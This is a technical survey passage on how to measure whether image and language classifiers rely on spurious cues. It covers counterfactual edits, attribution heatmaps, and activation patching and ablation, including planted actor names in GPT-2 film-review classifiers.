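An edit to a sentence is rarely guaranteed to change only the cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) avoids writing edits by using tasks whose inputs have two parts. One of its datasets is MultiNLI (MNLI), where the labels are "follows", "contradicts" and "neither" and the negation cue is in the second sentence. Networks trained on the second sentences alone reached up to 61.7% accuracy, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

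Their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original pairs and keep those that it labels as "follows" or "contradicts".
2. Replace the first sentence of each pair with one from a randomly chosen example. The two sentences are now almost always unrelated, so the correct answer is "neither".
3. Record the share of predictions that change, averaged over five random replacements per pair.

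The test replaces the part of the input that should matter and keeps the part with the cue, so an unchanged prediction indicates that the network relies on the cue. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 new pairs by hand in each of their ten datasets and found that the correct answer had changed as expected in 92% to 100% of them. They dropped an eleventh dataset, SNLI, because the expected answer, "neither", was correct for only 70% of its new pairs. SNLI's sentences come from image captions, and two captions about "a man" can easily contradict each other.

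Networks fine-tuned on MNLI changed between 47% and 82% of their predictions. On RTE, a similar dataset with weaker correlations between the second sentence and the label, they changed at least 97%.

A correlation in the training data makes a shortcut possible, but it did not reliably predict whether the networks used one. In the reading-comprehension datasets, networks that saw only part of the input beat the most-common-answer baseline by 32 to 71 percentage points. That is a stronger correlation than in MNLI, where the advantage was mostly 20 to 30 points. Yet networks trained on the full reading-comprehension inputs changed more than 95% of their predictions.

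Ordinary accuracy did not reveal large differences in reliance. T5-large, a language model, had an accuracy of 89.3% on MNLI and changed 71.5% of its predictions in the test. Adding mismatched pairs labelled "neither" to its training data left its accuracy at 89.3% but raised the share of changed predictions to 99.7%. However, the added pairs were made in the same way as the test pairs, so the network may have learned to spot unrelated sentences and still use negation as a cue when the sentences are related.

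The researchers also tested GPT-3 with and without worked examples in its prompt. It changed 93% of its predictions on MNLI with no examples, but only 62% with three examples of each label, even though its accuracy had improved. They suggest GPT-3 may have memorised parts of the dataset, which would explain both results, but they couldn't check its training data.

A network can score highly and still rely on a spurious cue. Elazar and colleagues note that a network could do almost perfectly by relying on the number of words the two sentences share. Random pairs share few words, so replacing the first sentence also removes that cue, and the network changes its prediction for the wrong reason.

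### Generating edits for many cues

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test word overlap and other cues by editing the text. They first ask GPT-4o to propose superficial patterns in MNLI and write each as a short program that returns true or false. After removing duplicates and weakly correlated patterns, they keep ten, each associated with one label.

The next step is a screening test on conflict inputs, which are training examples where the pattern is present but points to the wrong label. If the network predicts the pattern's label more often on these inputs than on examples without the pattern, the pattern passes the screening test. This doesn't show that the network uses the pattern, because examples with and without it may differ in other ways.

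In the last step, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the two sentences. The program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the correct label has not changed. Ravuru and Srivastava then measure how far the probability of the pattern's label falls. They count a pattern as used if the average fall is more than 3 percentage points and statistically significant at the 1% level.

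They fine-tuned the language models BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, three times each. All ten patterns passed the screening on both models. The edits confirmed nine patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, the same ones in every training run. The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern, so a ratio of 1 would mean no correlation.

| Pattern | Label it points to | Odds ratio | Fall in probability (points) | Edited examples | Confirmed on |
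|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.5 | 15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.3 | 11.1 | 93 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | 7.9 | 421 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.4 | 6.8 | 78 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | 7.4 | 27 | Neither |

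The falls appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's was below 3 points for the pattern in the fourth row.

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a network uses it. The general point agrees with the attentiveness test, but this row is poor evidence for it. Removing this pattern lowered the probability by more than removing the pattern in the row above, which counted as confirmed on BERT. This one wasn't confirmed because only 27 edited examples were available. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval from roughly a 17-point fall to a 2-point rise, so the data are compatible with a larger effect than any of the nine confirmed patterns had. A standard power calculation shows that detecting an effect of the observed size would take about 120 examples.

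Some of the edits also changed the correct label. A person checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found that five had weakened the relation between the sentences, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". If 10% of the edits turn a contradiction into "neither", even a perfect classifier that uses no shortcut will show an average drop of about 10 points, because the probability it assigns to "contradicts" should fall from near 100% to near zero on those examples. Most of the effects in the table are no larger than that. The five were borderline cases, so the real bias is probably smaller than 10 points.

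RoBERTa's results help to resolve this for some patterns. Both networks received the same edited examples, so a changed meaning should affect RoBERTa too. For the pattern in the fourth row, RoBERTa's average change was close to zero, so changed meanings are unlikely to explain BERT's fall of 6.8 points. The same argument doesn't work for word overlap, because the probability fell on both networks.

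Another drawback of the 3-point threshold is that it applies to probabilities. If a network starts at 50%, its logit needs to fall by only 0.12 to meet the threshold, but if it starts at 99%, the logit needs to fall by 1.42. A more confident network can therefore miss the threshold even if it relies on the cue just as much.

As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava removed words such as "excellent" from two sets of film reviews, and BERT's average probability fell by less than 1 point on both. They regard this as the right result because such words express the sentiment itself and are not shortcuts. But a network that judges sentiment well should depend on these words. The probability more likely changed so little because the edits had to keep each review positive or negative, so the remaining words still conveyed the sentiment. BERT may also have been too confident for its probabilities to move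 much. The result shows that many edits barely change the probability, but it doesn't show that the procedure can tell shortcuts from core features.

That distinction still depends on human judgement. In CivilComments, removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, but those words often make a comment toxic. Removing religious terms lowered the probability by 43 points, and those terms are much easier to call a spurious cue.

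### What it means to "keep using" a removed cue

Composite images allow much cleaner edits. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) replaced the background of each Waterbirds image with one of the opposite type and left the bird's pixels unchanged. They also used UrbanCars, a dataset of composite images labeled by car type, with two cues, the background and an extra object. For these images, they either replaced the background or deleted the object. They tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and kept the image pairs for which the edit lowered the logit of the original prediction by at least 0.5, whether or not the predicted label changed.

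The paper's subtitle is *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, which might suggest that a classifier continues to use a background that is no longer in the picture. The experiment tests something narrower. Wang and Lu use activation patching at one layer $l$ at a time, and they replace only the activations at the cue's location with those from the edited image. They score the result by

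$$W_l = \frac{z(x)-z_l^{\text{patched}}}{z(x)-z(x')},$$

where $z(x)$ is the logit for the original image, $z(x')$ the logit for the edited image and $z_l^{\text{patched}}$ the logit after the replacement. A score of 1 means that the replacement has the same effect as editing the image, and 0 means that it has no effect.

In 86% to 93% of the retained pairs, $W_l$ fell to 0.2 or lower and stayed there for at least three consecutive layers. The median layer at which this began was about 60% of the way through the network. By then the background's influence had spread to activations at other locations, so replacing the activations at the background's original location no longer removed that influence. "Keep using" refers to this continued influence.

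Some of this follows from the architecture. A standard vision transformer computes its prediction from a separate class token, whose activations don't correspond to any part of the image. Wang and Lu never replace that token, so $W_l$ must be zero at the last layer, no matter how strongly the network relies on the background.

The result is more of a warning about internal interventions, since replacing late activations at the cue's location can have little effect even when the network relies heavily on the cue. It gives no reason to think that editing the input and reading only the output misses reliance. Such a test measures the denominator of $W_l$, and changing the background in the image changes everything the network computes from it, wherever that information goes. The test doesn't show the route by which the cue acts.

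The percentages also don't measure how often networks use backgrounds, because Wang and Lu had already excluded pairs in which the background mattered little or had the opposite effect.

### Separating the cue's effect from the edit's

Few datasets are as easy to edit as Waterbirds. Wang and Lu edited a dataset of dog pictures that had no separate layers for the dog and the background. They needed matching outlines of each dog from two image models, and a third model to fill in the scene from which they took the new background. They then searched that scene for remaining or newly generated animals. Even after such checks, an edit may introduce other differences that a network can respond to, such as blurred edges or odd lighting in a picture, or a change of length or style in a sentence.

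Control edits provide a *noise floor*, the amount by which the output changes when the edit is irrelevant to the cue. For backgrounds, a control could replace one lake with another lake by the same procedure. For negation, the same language model could reword a phrase that has nothing to do with negation. Suppose the disturbance from editing is equally large for both kinds of edit, averages zero and is independent of the cue's effect. Then the average squared changes satisfy

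$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{cue}}^2] = \mathbb{E}[\text{effect}^2] + \mathbb{E}[D_{\text{control}}^2].$$

If the root-mean-square change in the logit is 1.3 for cue edits and 0.5 for control edits, the cue's own effect is $\sqrt{1.3^2-0.5^2} = 1.2$. If the two changes are about equal, there is no measurable reliance on the cue above the noise.

Control edits don't detect changes to the core feature that only the cue edit causes. For example, deleting "never" is much more likely to change the meaning of a sentence than rewording "yesterday". The control from the texture-suppression experiment, a *reference network* trained on data in which the cue has no correlation with the label, can help here too. It should still respond if an edit damages the core feature, but its training doesn't reward using the cue. If both networks respond equally to the edits, the edits are probably changing more than the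 cue. Tanaka and colleagues' reference network is an especially clean control because its inputs contain nothing that the edit can change.

A reference network is not always neutral. Most image and language networks are pretrained on large collections in which ducks often appear near water, and later training on balanced data may not remove that association completely. If some of it remains, the comparison will understate reliance on the cue. The reference network may also have learned the core feature better, which would make it more sensitive when that feature is damaged.

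Paired tests cover only the cues and variants that someone thought to edit. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their programs can't express shortcuts such as topic or style. Even for a known cue, such as a land background, a network may respond to bamboo forests and not to meadows. If a researcher tests ten random land backgrounds and none affects the output, the 95% upper bound on the share that do is still 26%, calculated as for conflict inputs with no errors.

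A finding of no effect also needs a stated tolerance, because no experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. If the logit changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 across inputs, it takes about 400 pairs to estimate the average change to within 0.05. Even then, the average could be near zero because opposite effects on different inputs cancel.

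## Attribution methods as evidence of reliance

Attribution methods score every part of an input, usually as a heatmap, so they seem to remove the need to guess the cue in advance. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), for example, used the attribution method LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. It is less clear whether a heatmap can show how much a network relies on a cue, or that the network has stopped relying on it.

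### How Integrated Gradients and LIME compute a score

The simplest attribution method uses the gradient, which is how quickly the output changes when a pixel becomes slightly brighter. Gradients can mislead when a network is confident. Suppose the imaginary bird classifier, which adds 5 for the bird and 1 for the background, turns its score into a probability. A duck on a lake scores 6, which gives a probability of 99.75%. At that score, the probability curve is almost flat, so the gradient is only 0.0025 for both the bird's contribution and the background's.

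Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced *Integrated Gradients*, which adds up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline input, often a black image, and gradually turns it into the real one. If $F$ is the output, $x$ the input and $\bar x$ the baseline, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

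The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value from $\bar x$ to $x$. The pixel scores add up to $F(x)-F(\bar x)$.

Suppose the baseline for the bird classifier is a picture in which neither the bird nor the background contributes anything. Between the baseline and the full picture, the probability rises from 50% to 99.75%, and Integrated Gradients attributes 41.5 points of the rise to the bird and 8.3 to the background. But removing the background's contribution from the full picture lowers the probability by only 0.4 points. The attribution score measures the cue's part in the rise from the baseline, which can be very different from the effect of editing the cue. If the output is the raw score instead of the probability, the background's attribution and the effect of removing it are both 1, but only because this network adds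 the evidence from the two features.

The scores also depend on the baseline. A pixel with the same value in the input and the baseline scores zero, however the network uses it, because the difference between the two values is a factor in the score. With a black baseline, a black mark scores zero even if it completely determines the prediction.

LIME uses no gradients. It works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
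2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the network on every copy and record the output for the class of interest.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from the parts that are on, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each part's coefficient is its score.

Suppose a network outputs 1 if a picture contains a duck or a lake, and 0 if it contains neither. A linear model fitted to the network's outputs on all four combinations, weighted equally, gives the duck and the lake a score of 0.5 each. If the original picture contains both, removing the lake doesn't change the output, because the duck is still there. The lake gets its score from the copies without a duck, where removing the lake does change the output.

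A high score on the cue therefore means that the output responded to that part of the input somewhere along the path or among the altered copies. This doesn't show that editing the cue would change the prediction, or even that the network responds to the cue itself. For instance, a high score on a blurred background could come from the blur or from the scenery.

### Networks with known reliance on an artefact

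Grading a heatmap requires knowing what the network uses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore built some networks that relied on a planted artefact and some that did not (*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognised ten dog breeds. The artefact was a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it always indicated one class, which was "pre-puberty" in the hand X-rays.

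They confirmed the reliance with a counterfactual edit, which provides the ground truth for judging the explanations. They added the artefact to images that lacked it and that the network did not assign to the artefact's class, then recorded what share moved into that class. They counted a network as reliant if this share was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every artefact and every class.

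Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) devised a similar procedure for text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* According to Adebayo and colleagues, that study found that how well an attribution method worked depended on the task, the shortcut and other properties of the dataset. A method that finds one planted word may therefore miss another kind of cue.

Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies), Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals on the way back through the network). They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the artefact, using an index of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and anything above 0.75 high. The results for Integrated Gradients were:

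| Similarity to a map of the artefact alone | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, reliant network | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Tag, normal network | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Blur, reliant network | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as much in normal networks as in networks that relied on it. With plain gradients on the dog pictures, the normal network's map was even closer to the ideal (0.76) than the reliant network's (0.71). Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting a tag that mattered, but it also produced the most false alarms. Earlier research found that methods of this type hardly depend on a network's later layers, so their maps may highlight any conspicuous object.

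None of the four methods reliably highlighted the blur, which covered the background and had no distinctive outline. LIME was not among them, but it would probably do poorly too, because it depends on dividing the image into suitable parts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried automatic segmentation for another method, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

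They also tested two other kinds of explanation. *Concept activation* measures how strongly a class score responds to a direction in the network's activations that represents a user-chosen concept. It detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for these cues explicitly, with fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but it struggled with blur. Scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not indicate a problem. *Training-point ranking* estimates which training images most influenced a prediction. When the test image contained the artefact, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too, but the user had to know which test image to choose.

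Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept scores, influential training images or only the predictions. Among those who didn't know about possible artefacts, the median rating for a network that relied on a spurious cue was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. The explanations made people more cautious, but no group clearly rejected the network. Among participants who did know, the median was 2 with concept scores, 3 with heatmaps or training images, and 4 with predictions alone.

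### False alarms and residual reliance

When a researcher is looking for unknown problems, a false alarm wastes only the time needed to check it. False alarms matter more when the researcher wants to know whether the network has stopped using a cue that is still in the picture. If the heatmap would highlight the cue whether or not the network uses it, the highlight is little evidence of reliance.

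Suppose half of the networks being tested rely on the tag, and a method highlights it in 90% of those networks and 60% of the others. If the method highlights the tag, the probability that the network relies on it rises from 50% to only 60%, because 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 20%. This example shows why success on networks known to rely on the tag isn't enough to show that a method can detect reliance.

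Adebayo and colleagues' "normal" networks may have relied slightly on the tag. The test recorded only predicted labels, so it would have missed small shifts in the scores, and some of the apparent false alarms could reflect this weak reliance. Weak reliance seems unlikely to explain why the maps barely differed from those of networks in which the tag changed at least 85% of the predictions. However, the study compared only extremes, and residual reliance often lies between them.

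### The reply: what a trained classifier can read from an explanation

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion by replacing the human observer with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 image networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier to detect this reliance using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on new images and on the remaining 60 networks. The classifier's accuracy is the *Explainer Divergence Score*, where 0.5 is chance.

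The method comes from information theory. For a perfect classifier, the average loss in bits would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\text{JS}},$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of network produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Real classifiers often fall too far short of perfect for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

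The experiments used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The artefact was a small square, a stripe or random noise over the whole image. Heatmaps from Integrated Gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on dSprites and between 0.99 and 1.00 on 3dshapes. Across the two datasets, explanations based on influential training images scored between 0.68 and 0.89, and those based on concepts scored between 0.57 and 0.74.

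Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity index that Adebayo and colleagues used. On that index, their artificial heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.97 for similarity to the correct map, while perfect heatmaps scored 1.00. Their own measure gave the noise 0.51, almost exactly chance. Adebayo and colleagues had reported a similarity close to zero for random images, so the index seems to depend heavily on how researchers scale and compare the maps.

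A better measure doesn't explain the whole disagreement, though, because participants in the user study also had trouble. The decisive difference is the information each observer had. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier had learned from thousands of labelled explanations of networks with the same artefact. It was never given a description of the square, but it could learn from these examples how the square affects a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues' uninformed participants had no such examples. The two studies are compatible if heatmaps contain information about reliance that people can't see without knowing what to look for. Cardozo and colleagues describe the information as often imperceptible to people. Training the classifier on networks with the square and testing it on networks with the stripe would better test whether it can detect an unknown cue.

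What the classifier detected is also uncertain. On images without the artefact, from classes unrelated to it, an accurate heatmap of the features in use would look the same for both kinds of network. Artificial heatmaps built on this assumption scored 0.49 on such images, as expected, but real heatmaps on 3dshapes scored at least 0.98. The classifier must have recognised some other trace of training on images with the artefact, which could survive after a network stops using the artefact. To measure residual reliance, the classifier's training set would have to include networks that had learned the artefact and then partly or wholly stopped using it.

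### Comparing heatmaps across networks

False alarms are less of a problem when the network is compared with one that is less likely to rely on the cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, by Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), introduces OSCAR, which compares three networks: the one under investigation, a baseline trained for the same task on balanced data, and a network trained to recognise the cue. One experiment used the blond-hair task from CelebA, with gender as the cue.

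The researchers compute heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which combines the feature maps of a late layer according to their gradients. They divide each map into regions, rank the regions by importance, and take each region's median rank over all test images. They then use linear regression to remove whatever the baseline's ranking can predict from the other two rankings. The correlation between the remainders, $e$, is the measure of reliance:

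$$\rho = \text{corr}(e_{\text{tested}},\, e_{\text{cue}}).$$

A high value means that the tested network departs from the baseline in the same regions as the network that recognises the cue.

With 50 conflict images among 10,000 (λ = 0.995), the correlation ρ was 0.96 for a ResNet-50 on CelebA. It was about 0.91 for the same architecture on CheXpert chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex. As the share of conflict images increased to 40%, the correlation fell and worst-group accuracy rose.

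They checked the maps by intervening in the network. Just before the last layer pools information from all locations, they reduced the weight of regions associated with the cue and increased the weight of those associated with the task. The control used the same map with its values moved to other locations. Worst-group accuracy was:

| | Original network | With the map | With shuffled maps (average) |
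|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| CheXpert, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

Attribution and intervention agreed well for the ResNet-50 on CelebA. On CheXpert, the intervention produced little or no gain even though ρ was high for both networks, so the correlation didn't predict how much the intervention would help. Achara and colleagues suggest that one map for the whole dataset fits poorly because the relevant signs of fluid appear in different places in different X-rays. The gain on CelebA may also overstate reliance on gender, since part of it could come from giving hair more weight.

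A correlation near zero would not establish full replacement, because regression on the baseline removes any reliance that the two networks share, and Achara and colleagues explicitly do not assume that the baseline is free of shortcuts. The significance test should also be read with caution, because it shuffles regions as if they were independent. Neighbouring regions often get nearly the same score, since the last feature maps of a ResNet-50 have only 7 × 7 positions for a standard image.

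### Masking the regions that the map identifies

In a successor study from August 2026, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues drop the assumption of one map per dataset. They compute the same kind of comparison for each image, then group images with similar maps. Most of their heatmaps use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer until it reaches the pixels.

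They tested these maps on five datasets, including their own version of Waterbirds. One intervention masked the eighth of the image most strongly associated with the cue on the map, another masked the eighth most strongly associated with the task, and a control masked random regions. A separate intervention changed the weights of regions inside the network, as in the earlier study. They measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. If the network relies on the cue and the map shows its location correctly, masking the cue should narrow the gap. The table gives the change in percentage points for ResNet-50 networks and group-level maps.

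| | Original gap | Cue regions masked | Task regions masked | Random regions masked | Internal reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 27.6 | +1.2 | +42.2 | +10.9 | −7.7 |
| CheXpert | 41.4 | −5.9 | +5.4 | −5.7 | −0.1 |
| Waterbirds | 24.2 | +1.7 | +58.8 | +35.1 | −5.4 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | 39.8 | +9.7 | +14.6 | +1.9 | −3.5 |
| ISIC2019 (skin lesions) | 25.0 | +2.2 | +6.7 | +15.2 | −1.0 |

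Masking the cue regions narrowed the gap only on CheXpert, where random masks did about as well. With vision transformers, masking narrowed the gap on two of the five datasets. The maps were much better at finding the core feature than the cue, and masking the task regions on Waterbirds severely hurt performance.

On CelebA and Waterbirds, masking the cue regions did less harm than masking random ones, but the experiment's design makes this result likely. The cue masks excluded the regions most important to the task, while the random masks could cover the bird. A mask over an eighth of the picture also leaves most of the background visible, so the network may still recognise water. Replacing the whole background would be a stronger check on the heatmaps.

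Internal reweighting with the group-level maps narrowed the average gap in all ten combinations of dataset and architecture, by 0.1 to 12.8 points. Some of these changes were smaller than the variation between training runs, and most of the original gap usually remained. As before, the intervention also amplified the task regions, so a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean less reliance on the cue. Achara and colleagues say that the masking tests aren't conclusive and that the maps shouldn't be read as ground truth about causes.

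### Finding candidate cues

Attribution is more convincing as a way of finding candidate cues than as evidence of reliance. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) developed *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, which sorts many heatmaps into clusters so that a person can inspect a few typical examples of each. This kind of analysis revealed that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Once a heatmap shows where a possible cue is, a researcher can edit that part of the image and measure the effect on the output.

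*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mainly compares ways of correcting networks. Several of these corrections require labels showing which training images contain the cue, so the study runs them once with the true labels and once with labels from the heatmap clusters. That comparison tests whether the clusters are useful for repair, not whether the scores match the effect of changing the cue. The clusters were unreliable when features were complex or conflict inputs were very rare. Clustering may be just as difficult for networks that have nearly replaced a cue, because the heatmaps of a weak cue differ less from the rest.

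Adebayo and colleagues also give advice on checking for a visible cue that someone already suspects. The image must contain the cue, and the heatmap must explain the score of the class associated with the cue. If the cue is unknown, neither condition is likely to be met by chance.

### Why a blank map cannot establish absence

Delzer and Bender point out that individual heatmaps can't show that a network consistently avoids a cue, since not every input contains it. If the cue appears in 1% of images, someone who inspects the heatmaps of 100 random images has a 37% chance of seeing none with the cue.

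A heatmap can be blank where the cue is present for several reasons. The cue may match the baseline, as a black mark does when Integrated Gradients starts from a black image. It may have no definite location, like blur. It may also be too weak to see next to the core feature, because people usually view heatmaps on a relative scale. In the worked two-feature model, the cue's share can shrink while its weight barely changes.

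Attribution maps can also hide residual reliance on conflict inputs, which are the natural place to look for it. If a network that still relies on the background correctly classifies a waterbird over land, the background's true contribution to the predicted class is negative. Delzer and Bender show a similar case in a network trained to recognise smiles, using data in which a bold watermark usually accompanied a smiling face. On one picture of a person who wasn't smiling, the mouth counted towards "not smiling" and the bold watermark counted against it. Layer-wise relevance propagation can display negative scores, but the Grad-CAM maps in the OSCAR study set them to zero, so a background that still favours the wrong class looks the same as one that the network ignores.

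## Ablation of the internal components that carry the cue

Ablation can identify the internal components through which the cue reaches the output, so it bears directly on the claim that there are none. A counterfactual edit shows how much the cue changes the output, and a heatmap suggests where the cue is in the input, but neither shows how the cue passes through the network.

Many of these experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. In each layer, *attention heads* copy information from one token to another, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) processes each token separately. Each of these components only adds its output to these numbers, so a researcher can replace that output and let the later layers run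 as usual.

### The procedure and its controls

An ablation study of a spurious cue has four steps:

1. Locate the components that seem to carry the cue, usually by patching each one in turn and ranking them by the change in the logit difference.
2. Ablate the highest-ranked components together.
3. Measure the change on aligned inputs, on conflict inputs and on inputs without the cue.
4. Repeat the ablation with the same number of randomly chosen components.

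If the chosen components carry the cue, ablating them should lower accuracy on aligned inputs, raise it on conflict inputs and barely change it on inputs without the cue. Ablating random components should not produce this pattern. A single random draw may be unrepresentative, so *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning in language models, uses five random draws of heads, all from outside the selected sets.

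Comparing an ablation's effect on inputs with and without the cue can change the conclusion. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a network that reads chest X-rays and may rely on annotations in the images. The study identified three heads whose attention concentrated on the annotations. Zeroing the main one changed 5% of 200 predictions, and zeroing all three changed 10%. Predictions changed at least as often on normal images as on those with the spurious annotations, so the increase doesn't show that the heads carry the cue. The study concludes that the annotation signal is spread over more components than attention reveals. The result would also be the same if the heads attended to the annotations but had little influence on the prediction, or if the network hardly used the annotations.

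### Total effect and the part through one component

Let $a$ be a film review with a planted actor's name, $a'$ the same review with a neutral name, and $Y$ the logit difference between the two labels. The total effect of the edit is $Y(a)-Y(a')$. Let $M$ be one attention head, and write $Y(a, M(a'))$ for the logit difference when the input is $a$ but the head's activation is replaced with its activation on $a'$.

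There are two ways to measure the head's part. The researcher can remove the planted name's influence from the head in the first run, or insert that influence into the head in the second:

$$\text{removal} = Y(a)-Y(a,M(a')), \qquad \text{insertion} = Y(a',M(a))-Y(a').$$

The literature calls these *noising* and *denoising*. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that they measure different quantities. The difference between them, removal minus insertion, is the *interaction*, which is how much the head's effect depends on whether the rest of the network also carries the name. The total effect is then

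$$Y(a)-Y(a') = \text{insertion} + \big[Y(a,M(a'))-Y(a')\big] + \text{interaction},$$

where the bracket is the effect that reaches the output without the head.

For example, suppose the planted name adds 1 to the logit difference through the head, 1 through the rest of the network, and another 1 only if both carry it. The total effect is 3. Removing the name's influence from the head lowers the logit difference by 2, but inserting that influence into the head alone adds only 1. Removing it from the rest of the network also lowers the logit difference by 2, so the two removal effects add up to 4, which is more than the total effect.

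The interaction is zero if the later layers just add the two contributions, and it tends to be small when the two inputs are similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of several language models by both measures. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 small on a grammar task in which a single word changed between singular and plural. The correlation was as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on a task with less similar inputs, in which the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Replacing one actor's name with another is a small edit, so the two measures probably agree fairly well there, but both are easy to compute.

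The effects of ablating components one at a time also don't predict the effect of ablating them together. In GPT-2 small, on the same sentence-completion task, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference less than ablating only the 26 heads that earlier research had identified as responsible.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves that patching a complete cut, a set of activations that every route from the edit to the output must cross, gives exactly the total effect. Patching a partial set can give more. In one of seven models in a sentiment experiment, patching only the positions of the adjective and the verb restored about 120% of the total effect. So if patching a chosen group of components restores 90%, it doesn't follow that the others carry only 10%.

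### Planted actor names in GPT-2

Eshuijs and colleagues applied patching, ablation and attribution to the same planted cue, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the three methods. They used a name-recognition program to find actors in film reviews and shortened each review to two sentences, around a name where possible. They could then replace the name without changing anything else. They call the name planted in positive training reviews the "good" actor and the one in negative training reviews the "bad" actor.

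They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 24,862 reviews, about 0.3% of which contained the planted names. (The paper later gives 0.03%, but its count of 72 reviews fits only the higher figure.) They tested each review with the original name, the good actor and the bad actor. Averaged over four trained networks, accuracy on positive reviews was 84% with the original name and 54% with the bad actor. On negative reviews it was 70% with the original name and 33% with the good actor. Swapping in the misleading name therefore lowered accuracy by a mean of 33 points, even though fewer than one in 300 training examples contained the correlation.

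Path patching, which comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), can trace the route a cue takes through a network. Unlike ordinary activation patching, it freezes the other heads at their original values, so the patched change reaches only a chosen receiver, such as the output or one later head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) shows that this corresponds to the *path-specific effect* in causal inference, the part of an effect that travels along selected paths.

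Eshuijs and colleagues ran path patching on 200 positive reviews containing the bad actor's name, replacing it with random neutral names of the same length and gender. They first measured each component's direct effect on the output. Head 2 of layer 11 (11.2) had the largest effect, followed by 10.10 and 10.6. All three are in the last two of GPT-2's 12 layers, which are numbered from 0. No MLP had a significant direct effect. In the second round, they looked for earlier components that act through these heads and found mainly MLPs, especially the one in the first layer. It thus appears that the first MLP enriches the representation of the name and the late heads, which the researchers call *Label Heads*, use it to push the output towards a label.

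The route also suggests that the late heads write evidence for a label based on the name alone, regardless of the rest of the review.

To test how much of the effect the route explains, they gave the network reviews with random names and inserted the bad actor's activations only along this route. On positive reviews, the bad actor's name lowered accuracy by 19.5 points and the inserted activations lowered it by 11.0, which they report as 57% of the effect. On negative reviews, where the name is an aligned cue, it raised accuracy by 16.6 points and the inserted activations raised it by 11.4, or 69% of the effect. The rest of the effect must involve other routes or interactions with them.

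### What ablating the heads changed

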